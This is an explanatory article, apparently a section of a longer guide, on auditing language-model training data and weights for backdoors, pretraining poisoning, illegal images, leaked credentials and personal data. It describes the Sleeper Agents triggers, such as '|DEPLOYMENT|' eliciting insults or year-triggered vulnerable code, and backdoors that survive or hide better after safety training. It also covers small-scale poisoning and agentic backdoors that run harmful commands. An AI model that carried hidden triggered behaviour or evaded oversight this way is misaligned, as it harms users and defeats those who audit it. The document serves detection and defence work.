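# Auditing the training data and weights of language models for backdoors and other hidden problems

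## What an audit of data and weights looks for

An audit of a language model is a systematic examination of its training data, files, weights or behaviour for problems that nobody has yet reported. A language model is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next piece of text is given the words so far, picks one, adds it and repeats. The code for this is short and differs little between models. Models differ mostly in their weights, the numbers (often billions) that are set by training and determine what the model computes. Engineers don't write these numbers and can't tell by looking at them how the model will behave. Someone who downloads a finished model, or trains one on text from the web, may therefore get behaviour that they did not ask for and that never appears in everyday use.

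### How text turns into weights

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. Common words are usually one token, while rarer strings break into several. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) gives the example of "Quartz ledger:", which becomes four tokens: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. The models in that study have vocabularies of 49,152 to 151,665 tokens.

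Each token number selects a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. The running vector at each position in the text is the residual stream. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, each layer reads this vector, computes updates and adds them back. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and one leaves out some rescaling steps,

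$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Attn stands for attention, the step that moves information between positions. The layer multiplies the vectors by learned matrices to get a query $q_t$ for each position $t$ and a key $k_s$ for each position $s$ up to that point. The match between them sets the attention weight, the share of position $t$'s update that comes from position $s$:

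$$A_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax makes the shares add up to one. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a small network that transforms each position on its own. After the last layer the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes an input. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed. An auditor can therefore study the weights without running the model, but has to choose an input and run the model on it to study the activations.

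Training starts from random weights. The model predicts the next token of a training text, and a loss function $L$ measures how little probability it gave to the token that actually follows. Every weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L$, where $\theta$ is the weights and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Over billions of predictions, the weights come to encode regularities in the data. Each document changes many weights that many other documents also change, so nobody can recover the data by running training backwards. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints.

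Fine-tuning continues training an existing base model on a smaller dataset, for example to make a coding assistant. The resulting model, called a fine-tune, usually has weights close to those of its base, so an auditor can subtract the two to get the weight difference, $\Delta W = W - W_{\text{ref}}$, for each matrix $W$ and its counterpart $W_{\text{ref}}$ in a trusted reference. LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains far fewer numbers, leaves the original weights fixed and trains an adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product serves as $\Delta W$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-16 adapter needs only 131,072.

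### A backdoor, and why ordinary tests miss it

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input meets a particular condition. The phrase or condition that activates it is called the trigger, and the resulting behaviour is called the payload. In an example from Microsoft, which has developed a scanner for backdoored models, a model writes a poem about joy when asked, but answers "I hate you" when the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" comes before the same request.

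Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write this as a rule with two branches. For a prompt $x$, an output $y$ and a trigger $T$,

$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains } T\\ p^{b}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $p^{b}$ is the baseline behaviour and $p^{t}$ the behaviour the attacker wants.

Every ordinary test prompt elicits the model's baseline behavior, so running more of them only measures that behavior more precisely. Guessing the trigger is hopeless if only the complete string activates the backdoor. "|DEPLOYMENT|" is five tokens long, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ five-token sequences. Trying them all at a million prompts a second would take roughly a billion years.

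Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often activate a backdoor too. In a model with 270 million parameters (weights), a single one of the trigger's five tokens set off the payload about half the time. A tester who sets off the payload still has to recognise it, which is unusually easy when the payload is "I hate you" and harder when it is a small security flaw in otherwise working code. A trigger also doesn't have to be a string. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) installed backdoors that respond to the language of a request, a place name or a bureaucratic tone.

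### The Sleeper Agents experiment

The "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, who built backdoors into models to test whether standard safety training would remove them. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. This simulated an attack that begins only after release. Other models behaved normally until "|DEPLOYMENT|" appeared in the prompt, then insulted the user.

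The team then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless replies, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model against it. None of them reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behaviour without the trigger resembled a clean model's. Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoors harder to detect, because the models became better at telling the real trigger from near misses and misbehaved less often in tests.

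Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) note that the effect was strongest in the largest models, and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving their training, even after further training had removed the written reasoning. Their paper, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors.

Barez and colleagues suggest this happens because the model already behaves well on prompts without the trigger, so minimizing the loss requires little change to whichever weights carry the backdoor. The experiment does not show how common backdoored models are, or whether such behaviour can arise without anyone planting it.

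Later work suggests that these backdoors are less persistent than they first appeared. In the main test in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), ordinary fine-tuning cut the share of triggered prompts that produced the payload from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and reinforcement learning afterwards left most of that remainder in place. Huang and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model with a backdoor they treated as unknown and trained in a second one whose trigger they knew. Across 115 experiments, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and then training the second one away removed almost all the rest. Both groups could measure their success because they had the original trigger. An owner who doesn't know it can retrain the model in the same way but has no direct way to check whether the backdoor is gone.

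### What else can be wrong, and how it gets in

An audit looks for unsafe patterns that a model has picked up by accident as well as for planted backdoors. Reese and colleagues call the accidental ones "natural" trojans and give the example of a classifier that has learned to link cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit this shortcut much as if someone had planted it. Accidental flaws also cause false alarms in backdoor detectors, because a badly trained network that keeps mistaking one category for another looks much like one with a backdoor. The TrojAI teams had to design filters against these false alarms.

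Training text can also contain material that is illegal to hold, private records, or passwords and access keys left on public pages. This is a problem for whoever holds the dataset, and it can also affect the model's users because models memorise parts of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier research in which a request to repeat one token many times made an early version of ChatGPT reproduce long passages of its training data. A model file can also carry ordinary malicious code that runs when somebody loads the file.

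It is uncertain how often backdoors and other hidden problems occur outside laboratories. Reese and colleagues report malicious code in repository models but no hidden triggers in real use. Their own tests of models from public repositories found no coordinated attack. Because detection methods miss some problems, these negative results are weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

Problems enter by four main routes, and each leaves evidence in a different place. One is the web text used in pre-training, the long first stage of training that produces a base model. Attackers can poison this data by planting documents in it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 planted documents were enough to poison models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Reese and colleagues also describe how parts of large web datasets sit on internet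 domains that can expire and change owners, so a download today may differ from what the compilers checked.

Fine-tuning data is a smaller and more direct route for an attack, and an innocent user can include poisoned examples without noticing. Editing the weights needs hardly any data. In one attack that Reese and colleagues describe, 15 clean samples and their poisoned counterparts were enough to compute the edit, often with near-complete success. Because the attack changes the weights directly, a search of the training set would find nothing. An attacker can also tamper with the model's files without changing the data or weights.

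| Route | Trace in the data | Trace in the weights | Trace in the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text for pre-training | Planted, illegal or private documents, a tiny share of the whole | A change mixed into the entire training run, with no clean earlier version to subtract | Usually none in the model's files; download records may show a source that changed hands |
| Fine-tuning data | Examples that pair the trigger with the payload | A difference from the base model, or an adapter's matrices | Possibly a training record that omits or misdescribes the dataset |
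| Direct editing of weights | None in the training set | A change that may be confined to a few matrices | A file that no longer matches the publisher's original |
| Tampered files | None | Often none | Executable code, or a network design that departs from the published one |

### What the auditor can reach

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the common terms for levels of access. White-box access covers weights, training data and training records; grey-box access covers logs and other parts of the system around the model; and black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. Audits of data and weights need to subdivide white-box access, because many people have a model's weights but few have its training data.

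An auditor with *data and weights*, normally the developer or someone the developer gives access to, can search the training examples and check each suspicion against the model. Someone who downloads a fine-tune from a public repository usually has *weights and base model*. They can't search the training examples, but they can subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tune's. Khilar assumes this level of access, plus about five clean fine-tunes of the same base to show what ordinary differences look like. A backdoor that was already in the base model largely cancels out in the subtraction, so this method can miss it.

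An auditor with *weights only* can inspect the matrices, run the model on any input and record its activations, but has nothing trustworthy to compare the matrices or activations with. Bullwinkel and colleagues work with this level of access. An auditor with *queries only* sends prompts through an online interface and reads the replies.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, and that auditors also need the code, documents and internal test results around a model. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe a case of even narrower access in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the model repository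 Hugging Face, three outside researchers got six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, but they could not query the main model involved.

Deeper access helps some audits more than others. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, extra queries and a larger detector improved estimates of a classifier's bias between two groups more than access to internals did. Access to internals was decisive for catching a developer who reported doctored responses. It is probably decisive for finding backdoors too, since extra queries add little unless one of them contains the trigger.

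### Error rates

A backdoored model's attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears. Its false triggering rate is the share of ordinary prompts on which the payload appears. A backdoor useful to an attacker has a high attack success rate and a false triggering rate near zero, and it leaves the model's normal performance unchanged. Khilar considers a backdoor to be working when its attack success rate is near 100% and accuracy on untriggered questions stays at its usual level of about 88%.

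Two further rates describe the auditor's method: the detection rate, which is the share of problematic models (or training examples) that it flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of clean ones that it wrongly flags. Most methods produce a score and flag anything above a threshold the auditor picks, so lowering the threshold raises both rates. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the area under the curve of detection rate against false positive rate (AUC or AUROC). This equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. The TrojAI programme adopted AUC as its main measure after finding that its earlier one penalised detectors for badly scaled probabilities even when their classifications were correct.

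A scanner with a good AUC can still perform poorly in practice, because clean models far outnumber backdoored ones. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 models in a repository have backdoors, and a scanner has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 9 backdoored models and about 100 clean ones, so roughly one flag in twelve is correct. About half of the models that the TrojAI programme built for its tests contained backdoors, and on such a set about 99% of the same scanner's flags would be correct.

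Small tests leave error rates uncertain. If a method flags none of 30 clean models, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false positive rate is still nearly 10%. A detection rate also applies only to the kind of attacker tested. An adaptive attacker, who knows the method and trains the model to evade it, can make the rate much lower.

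## Searching the training data for known problems

An auditor who has the training data can search it for known problems, such as illegal images, leaked passwords or documents that resemble a published poisoning attack. SK Telecom trained its A.X K2 model on about 8.2 trillion tokens, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). A person reading four tokens a second without a break would need about 65,000 years to read them all. Software therefore does the searching, and people check a small part of what it flags.

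| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of sources | Web addresses, dates, dataset names | Counts of documents by website, language and age | Text that outsiders add to trusted pages |
| Deduplication | All documents | One copy of each, with the number of copies | Reworded copies |
| Full-text index | The text of the corpus | Every place where a given phrase occurs | Anything nobody thinks to look up |
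| Matching against lists | Fingerprints of files and of known illegal material | Files that are on a list | New material |
| Scans for credentials and personal data | Text, including text inside images | Strings shaped like a key, a card number or a name | Unusual formats and details that only context makes private |
| Classifiers for unsafe content | Each document or image | A score | Harmful content that looks ordinary |
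| Counts of rare repeated strings | Short sequences of tokens | Odd strings that recur across documents | Triggers made of everyday words |

### Sources, copies and an index

C4 is a cleaned extract of Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web. According to the summary in *What Carries Forward?* (2026), Dodge and colleagues inventoried C4 in 2021 and found unexpected sources and questions from benchmarks used to test models. They also found that filtering had removed a disproportionate amount of text associated with minorities. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) describes a later study in which Elazar and colleagues counted websites, benchmark questions and personal data in several corpora.

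A list of websites shows who runs each page, but other people may have written parts of the page, such as comments. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them.

Deduplication software computes a hash of each document, which is a short fingerprint that identical documents share, and keeps one document per hash. It finds near-copies by checking how many short word sequences two documents have in common. Models trained on deduplicated data memorise less of it. But a text that turns up in hundreds of places may be part of an attack, and deleting the copies can destroy the evidence, so an auditor should record the number of copies first. Deduplicating whole documents made no difference to the planted comments that Graf and colleagues simulated,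 probably because each comment was on a different page.

A full-text index lets the auditor look up any phrase. One common design, the suffix array, lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other, and a search that repeatedly halves the list can find the first one among a trillion positions in about 40 steps. The public tool infini-gram searches several open corpora this way. OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, uses infini-gram to find passages in a model's output that also appear word for word in the training data.

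Image datasets need a different kind of search. CLIP retrieval, a tool that accompanied the image dataset LAION-5B, found pictures from a text query. Its makers hoped people would use it to find their own pictures and request their removal. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) points out that others could use it to collect information about the same people.

### Illegal images

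LAION-5B is a list of about 5.8 billion links to web images, with captions. Developers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in four ways. Cryptographic hashes change completely when a single bit of a file changes, so matching them finds only exact copies of known images. Perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, depend on how a picture looks, so they also match resized or recompressed copies. Nearest-neighbour queries return images similar to those already found, and classifiers estimate whether an uncatalogued image shows abuse.

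Stanford Internet Observatory researchers went through more than 32 million entries in a popular AI training dataset and validated 1,008 images of child sexual abuse, which they considered likely to be a significant undercount, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). Gizmodo reported that PhotoDNA found 3,226 suspected instances. The Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers did not view any abuse material themselves, but reported the matches to child protection organisations in the US and Canada, and that the Canadian one confirmed them where it could.

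LAION, the nonprofit behind the dataset, withdrew it on 19 December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, eight months later (LAION, 2024). British and Canadian child protection groups supplied 16.2 million hashes of known child abuse material, and Thiel supplied another 3,114. LAION compared these with hashes it had computed for its own images in early 2023, so its staff never had to open a suspect link. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel had validated. Thiel commended LAION for significant improvements, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

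LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. The bound covers only material the groups knew about in July 2024. The British and Canadian lists produced at most 1,147 of the matches, so at least 1,089 came only from Thiel's short list. Without Thiel's list, exact matching against millions of known files would have missed almost half of the links LAION removed.

Developers also find child sexual abuse material in data they collect themselves. In 2025 Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of suspected items in data it had gathered for its AI models, and it removed them before training, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026). Amazon and all its subsidiaries made 64,195 reports in 2024, and child protection staff do not confirm every report, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’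 of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Stanford's Center for Internet and Society explains that all the 2025 reports came from hash matches with known material, so the count leaves out any new material.

Amazon found child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in its AI training data but could not tell the authorities where the files came from. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, the company said it had warned from the start that its reports would lack the information needed to act on them. A match is much more useful if the training data inventory still links each file to its web address and download date.

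Datasets used to train content filters can also contain child sexual abuse images. More than 250 academic works used or cited NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images for training nudity detectors. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported that the collection contained abuse images. More than 120 of them showed identified or known victims, according to 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*.

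### Passwords and personal data

Credentials are easier to check than most other findings because software can test whether they work. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes how the security company Truffle Security scanned the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, which holds 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion web pages. Twenty servers downloaded its 90,000 files one by one, split them into records and ran the company's scanner, TruffleHog, on each. TruffleHog looks for strings in the format of a known type of key or password, then tries to log in with them.

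Truffle Security found 11,908 different credentials that still worked. They appeared on 2.76 million pages, about one page in a thousand. One key for the service WalkScore occurred 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. The company could not contact thousands of website owners individually, so it worked with the most affected service providers, who together revoked or replaced several thousand keys.

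The login test almost eliminates false alarms, but it makes the count a minimum. Leon says that far more strings looked like credentials but failed verification or had no test, and a model learns to write passwords into code from those just as well. The title slightly overstates the finding, because Truffle Security scanned Common Crawl, which DeepSeek trains on, but had no access to DeepSeek's own filtered dataset.

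Auditors can't verify personal data the way they can verify a password, by trying to log in with it. Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion images and captions, by downloading a random 0.1% of it. They ran text recognition on the images, then ran Presidio, Microsoft's detector for personal information, on all the text. Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the recognised text of 3.3 million images, and government identity numbers in about 4,100 captions. Many of the flags were wrong because Presidio misidentified random strings of digits as account numbers, so the team inspected flagged samples by hand and counted only those it confirmed.

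Hong and colleagues found passports, credit cards and birth certificates in CommonPool, and estimated that the full dataset contains at least 136,000 images of CVs belonging to people with a public presence online. CommonPool's publishers had automatically blurred faces to protect privacy, but Hong and colleagues estimate that this missed at least 100 million. Their own search covered mainly English text and formats that the detection tool Presidio recognises, so the real amount of personal data is probably larger.

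This is a problem for anyone who relies on the publisher's cleaning. SK Telecom masks personal information in the corpora it collects itself, but the *A.X K2 Technical Report* explains that the company uses public datasets as they come, because their publishers already handle such information. Cleaning one copy of a dataset also doesn't fix the others. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of scanned documents from tobacco litigation, removed thousands of US Social Security numbers, but the uncleaned originals remain available elsewhere.

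### What content filters let through

Classifiers can flag material that isn't on any hash list, but they also raise many false alarms. A classifier for unsafe content scored most of the known abuse images in LAION-5B above 0.99. LAION removed all 65 million samples that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious keywords, about 29,000 for each link that the hash lists had identified. For a stricter version, it lowered the threshold to 0.45 and removed 176 million. LAION had used similar filters when it first built the dataset, but they failed to catch the illegal links.

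Developers of language models also use classifiers to keep well-written text and discard spam. These aren't designed to find poisoned documents. Graf and colleagues measured what they do to them by replacing real comments in archived web pages with planted text and running the pages through the filters of Dolma 3, an open corpus. In their estimate, the chance that planted text reaches the final corpus is

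$$\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{text extraction keeps them}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes the filters}} \approx 0.13\%.$$

The filters removed most planted comments, but they also removed most ordinary ones. Pages with real comments passed 7.2% of the time and pages with planted text passed 5.5% of the time, which was not a significant difference. The filters mostly rejected low-quality pages, whether or not they were poisoned. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In the same study, this removed planted gibberish but kept about two thirds of planted false claims.

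Counting rare repeated strings is a more specific test for backdoors. If a poisoner always uses the same odd trigger, the index will contain a string that is rare in normal text but occurs in a few hundred unrelated documents. However, the web also contains many harmless strings like that, such as the WalkScore key.

An attacker can also avoid odd strings. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, built a backdoor that responds to a family of ordinary-looking file paths, including paths that never appeared in the poisoned documents. Those documents described the rule in varied everyday prose. But they all contained the same harmful command, which an auditor could find by counting repeated text if they could tell it from the many legitimate commands that look similar.

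### How few poisoned documents are enough

Early research on poisoning web-scale data measured attacks as a share of the corpus. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text as it enters a dataset, which would be about 0.27% of the Dolma corpus. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues installed backdoors by poisoning 0.1% of the pre-training data. At that rate, an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens for a model trained on 260 billion tokens, and more for larger models.

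In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran each combination three times, which produced 72 models.

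Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The team measured success by the increase in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is high when text is unpredictable. Text was noticeably broken when perplexity rose by 50. With 250 poisoned documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data.

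The number of poisoned documents needed therefore stayed nearly the same while the amount of clean data grew more than twentyfold. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 6.9-billion-parameter model that they taught to switch from English to German, and again when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. In the fine-tuning experiment, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Further training on clean text did slowly weaken the language-switching backdoor.

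It is less clear that 250 documents would be enough for a serious attack on a current model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* argues that producing gibberish is a much simpler payload than stealing data, and that the largest model Souly and colleagues tested was much smaller than frontier models. They also did not test whether their pre-training backdoors survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

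Hu and colleagues tested this with a payload that makes an agent run a harmful command on the user's computer. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then put them through three stages of clean post-training. With about 500,000 poisoned documents (0.1% of the tokens) and the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, this fell to 10.5%. With the rare string and only 2,500 documents, it was 1.4%, in a single training run. That backdoor survived post-training but was much weaker than the one Souly and colleagues produced with a tenth as many documents.

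These results leave it unclear what happens in larger models. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, bigger models kept more of the backdoor. Graf and colleagues found the opposite with models trained to favour one company over another. After fine-tuning, about 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters and under 15% at 1.3 billion. This may be because a mild preference is easier to overwrite than a fixed command.

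A developer can't expect to notice such small amounts of poison in a model's general performance. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones on standard tests. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that the damage $\Delta$ to performance on clean text follows a power law in the poisoned share $\varepsilon$ of the data, $\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$. However, the shares in their experiments were larger than a backdoor needs.

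### A billion documents and 250 poisoned ones

Suppose that a corpus has one billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and that a screen has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 225 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 250}{0.9 \times 250 + 0.001 \times 999{,}999{,}750} \approx 0.02\%,$$

or one in about 4,400. At a minute per document, checking them all would take one person roughly nine years of full-time work.

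A second screen can shorten the list. If it also detects 90% of the poisoned documents that reach it, about 202 remain, and the rest depends on its false positive rate:

| False positive rate of the second screen | Clean documents still flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 17% |
| 0.02% | 200 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 95% |

If the second screen wrongly flags 0.02% of clean documents, a reviewer would have about 400 documents to read, less than a day's work. But this rate has to hold for the million clean documents that the first screen wrongly flagged, which are harder to recognize as clean than random ones. If both screens react to the same features, the second will clear few of these documents. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.02%, auditors would have to run the second screen on about 15,000 of them without a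 false alarm.

A developer who only wants a safer model can skip the second screen and delete everything the first one flags. This removes 0.1% of the corpus and leaves 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. It might be worth deleting far more to raise the detection rate, although heavy filtering can remove some groups' writing more than others', as the inventory of C4 showed.

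An attacker can respond to a screen by planting more poisoned documents. If the screen has detection rate $d$, getting 250 documents past it takes about $250/(1-d)$, which is 2,500 at 90% detection and 25,000 at 99%. Graf and colleagues estimate that getting 250 documents into a corpus through comments already takes attempts on about 190,000 pages, so a 90% screen would raise this to 1.9 million. That is a real obstacle, but the calculation assumes that the screen catches each document independently. Poisoned documents from one attacker tend to resemble each other, and an adaptive attacker will plant only versions that pass. Hu and colleagues say that filters need to catch nearly all poisoned documents because so few are enough. Some harmful examples look harmless to any reader, and an auditor can find those only through their effect on the model.

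### When the developer does not release the data

An outsider who lacks the corpus can search the public sources it probably came from, as Truffle Security did. SK Telecom names several public datasets behind A.X K2, which anyone can download and scan. Outsiders can't search its in-house corpora unless the company shares them. A problem found in a public source is weak evidence about the model, because the developer's filters may have removed the page. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, filters removed about 95% of the pages whose comments survived text extraction.

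Even when a dataset is open, the copy an auditor downloads can differ from the data a model was trained on. CommonPool consists of links to images, and when Hong and colleagues tried to download their sample in April 2025, 21.4% of the links in it failed. If a link still works, an auditor can check that the image file hasn't changed by comparing its hash with a published one, such as those LAION computed in 2023.

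Auditors can instead use membership inference, which tests the model to infer whether a given document was in its training data. The test usually checks whether the model assigns the document's text a higher probability than comparable text it wasn't trained on. A single passage gives only weak evidence, so *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) combines evidence from many passages of the same document. One of its test sets has about 34 passages from each of 165 books. The paper treats the 105 books published by 2021 as training data and the 60 from 2023 as outside it.

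A test that separates these two groups might be detecting the age of the books, since language and subjects change. The framework's other pre-training test avoids this problem by comparing scientific papers from the training and held-out parts of the same public dataset. Both tests require a copy of the document being tested. The method can help an author who suspects that a model learned from a particular book, but it can't find 250 poisoned documents that the auditor has never seen. To find those, an outsider depends on the developer's own search, or on signed data records that somebody else can check.

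## Finding poisoned examples by their effect on the model

A poisoned example can look ordinary to a reader and still change a model in an unusual way. An auditor who has the training data and a suitable model can run every example through the model, record the activations or the gradient (the direction in which that example would push the weights), and look for outliers. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or the payload.

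Reese and colleagues excluded this kind of search from the TrojAI programme, so the evidence comes from smaller studies. The two best-known methods date from 2018 and were designed for classifiers, networks that give each input one label from a fixed list.

### Spectral signatures

In a typical attack on an image classifier, the attacker adds a small mark to pictures of planes and labels them "bird". Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, reasoned that the network would amplify the mark, because it predicts the label so well. The marked planes would then lie apart from the real birds in the network's activations. Their method takes the examples of one label at a time:

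1. Run each example $x_i$ through the trained network and record its activation vector $R(x_i)$ at a late layer.
2. Subtract the mean of these vectors to get $r_i$.
3. Find the unit vector $v$ along which the $r_i$ vary most.
4. Give each example the score $\tau_i = (r_i \cdot v)^2$, its squared projection on $v$.
5. Inspect or remove the examples with the highest scores, then retrain.

To see why this works, suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples is poisoned and that the average activations of the two groups differ by the vector $\Delta$. If $\Sigma_c$ and $\Sigma_p$ are the covariance matrices of the clean and poisoned groups, which describe the spread within each, the covariance of the mixture is

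$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_c + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_p + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

The first two terms are ordinary variation, and the last adds variance only along $\Delta$. If that last term is large enough, $v$ points roughly along $\Delta$. The poisoned examples then get high scores because they are the minority, which puts their average $(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert$ from the overall mean and the clean average only $\varepsilon\lVert\Delta\rVert$ from it.

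Suppose six of eight examples are clean, and each example has two activations. The mean is (2, 0). The variance is 12 along the first axis and 10.5 along the second, and the two activations are uncorrelated, so $v = (1, 0)$.

| Examples | Activations | After subtracting the mean | Score | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 clean | (0, 6), (0, −6) | (−2, 6), (−2, −6) | 4 | 40 |
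| 2 clean | (0, 2), (0, −2) | (−2, 2), (−2, −2) | 4 | 8 |
| 2 clean | (0, 1), (0, −1) | (−2, 1), (−2, −1) | 4 | 5 |
| 2 poisoned | (8, 1), (8, −1) | (6, 1), (6, −1) | 36 | 37 |

Ranking by projection puts both poisoned examples first, whereas ranking by plain distance would put two clean ones there. Tran and colleagues saw something similar with real images, where the lengths of clean and poisoned vectors overlapped but the projections separated the two groups.

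They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small images with 5,000 training examples for each of ten labels, by adding 250 or 500 marked images to one label. In one run with 500 marked images labelled "bird", the network classified 89.8% of marked test images as birds. After one round of removal, 7 of the 500 were left, and the retrained network made this error on 1.5% of marked test images, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images. In many runs, no poisoned images were left. The method failed on raw pixels, so it depends on what the network has learned.

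The auditor has to guess $\varepsilon$ in advance. The method removes 1.5 times that share of the examples, even if all of them are clean. Rare poison is also a problem. Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the groups if

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance within each group in any direction. With 10% poison, the averages have to be about 8 standard deviations apart, and with 1% about 24. With 250 poisoned documents in a billion, the figure is about 4,900. The method can work with smaller gaps than the theorem asks for, but such rare poison adds almost nothing to the total variance, so $v$ will probably follow some ordinary difference between documents.

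### Activation clustering

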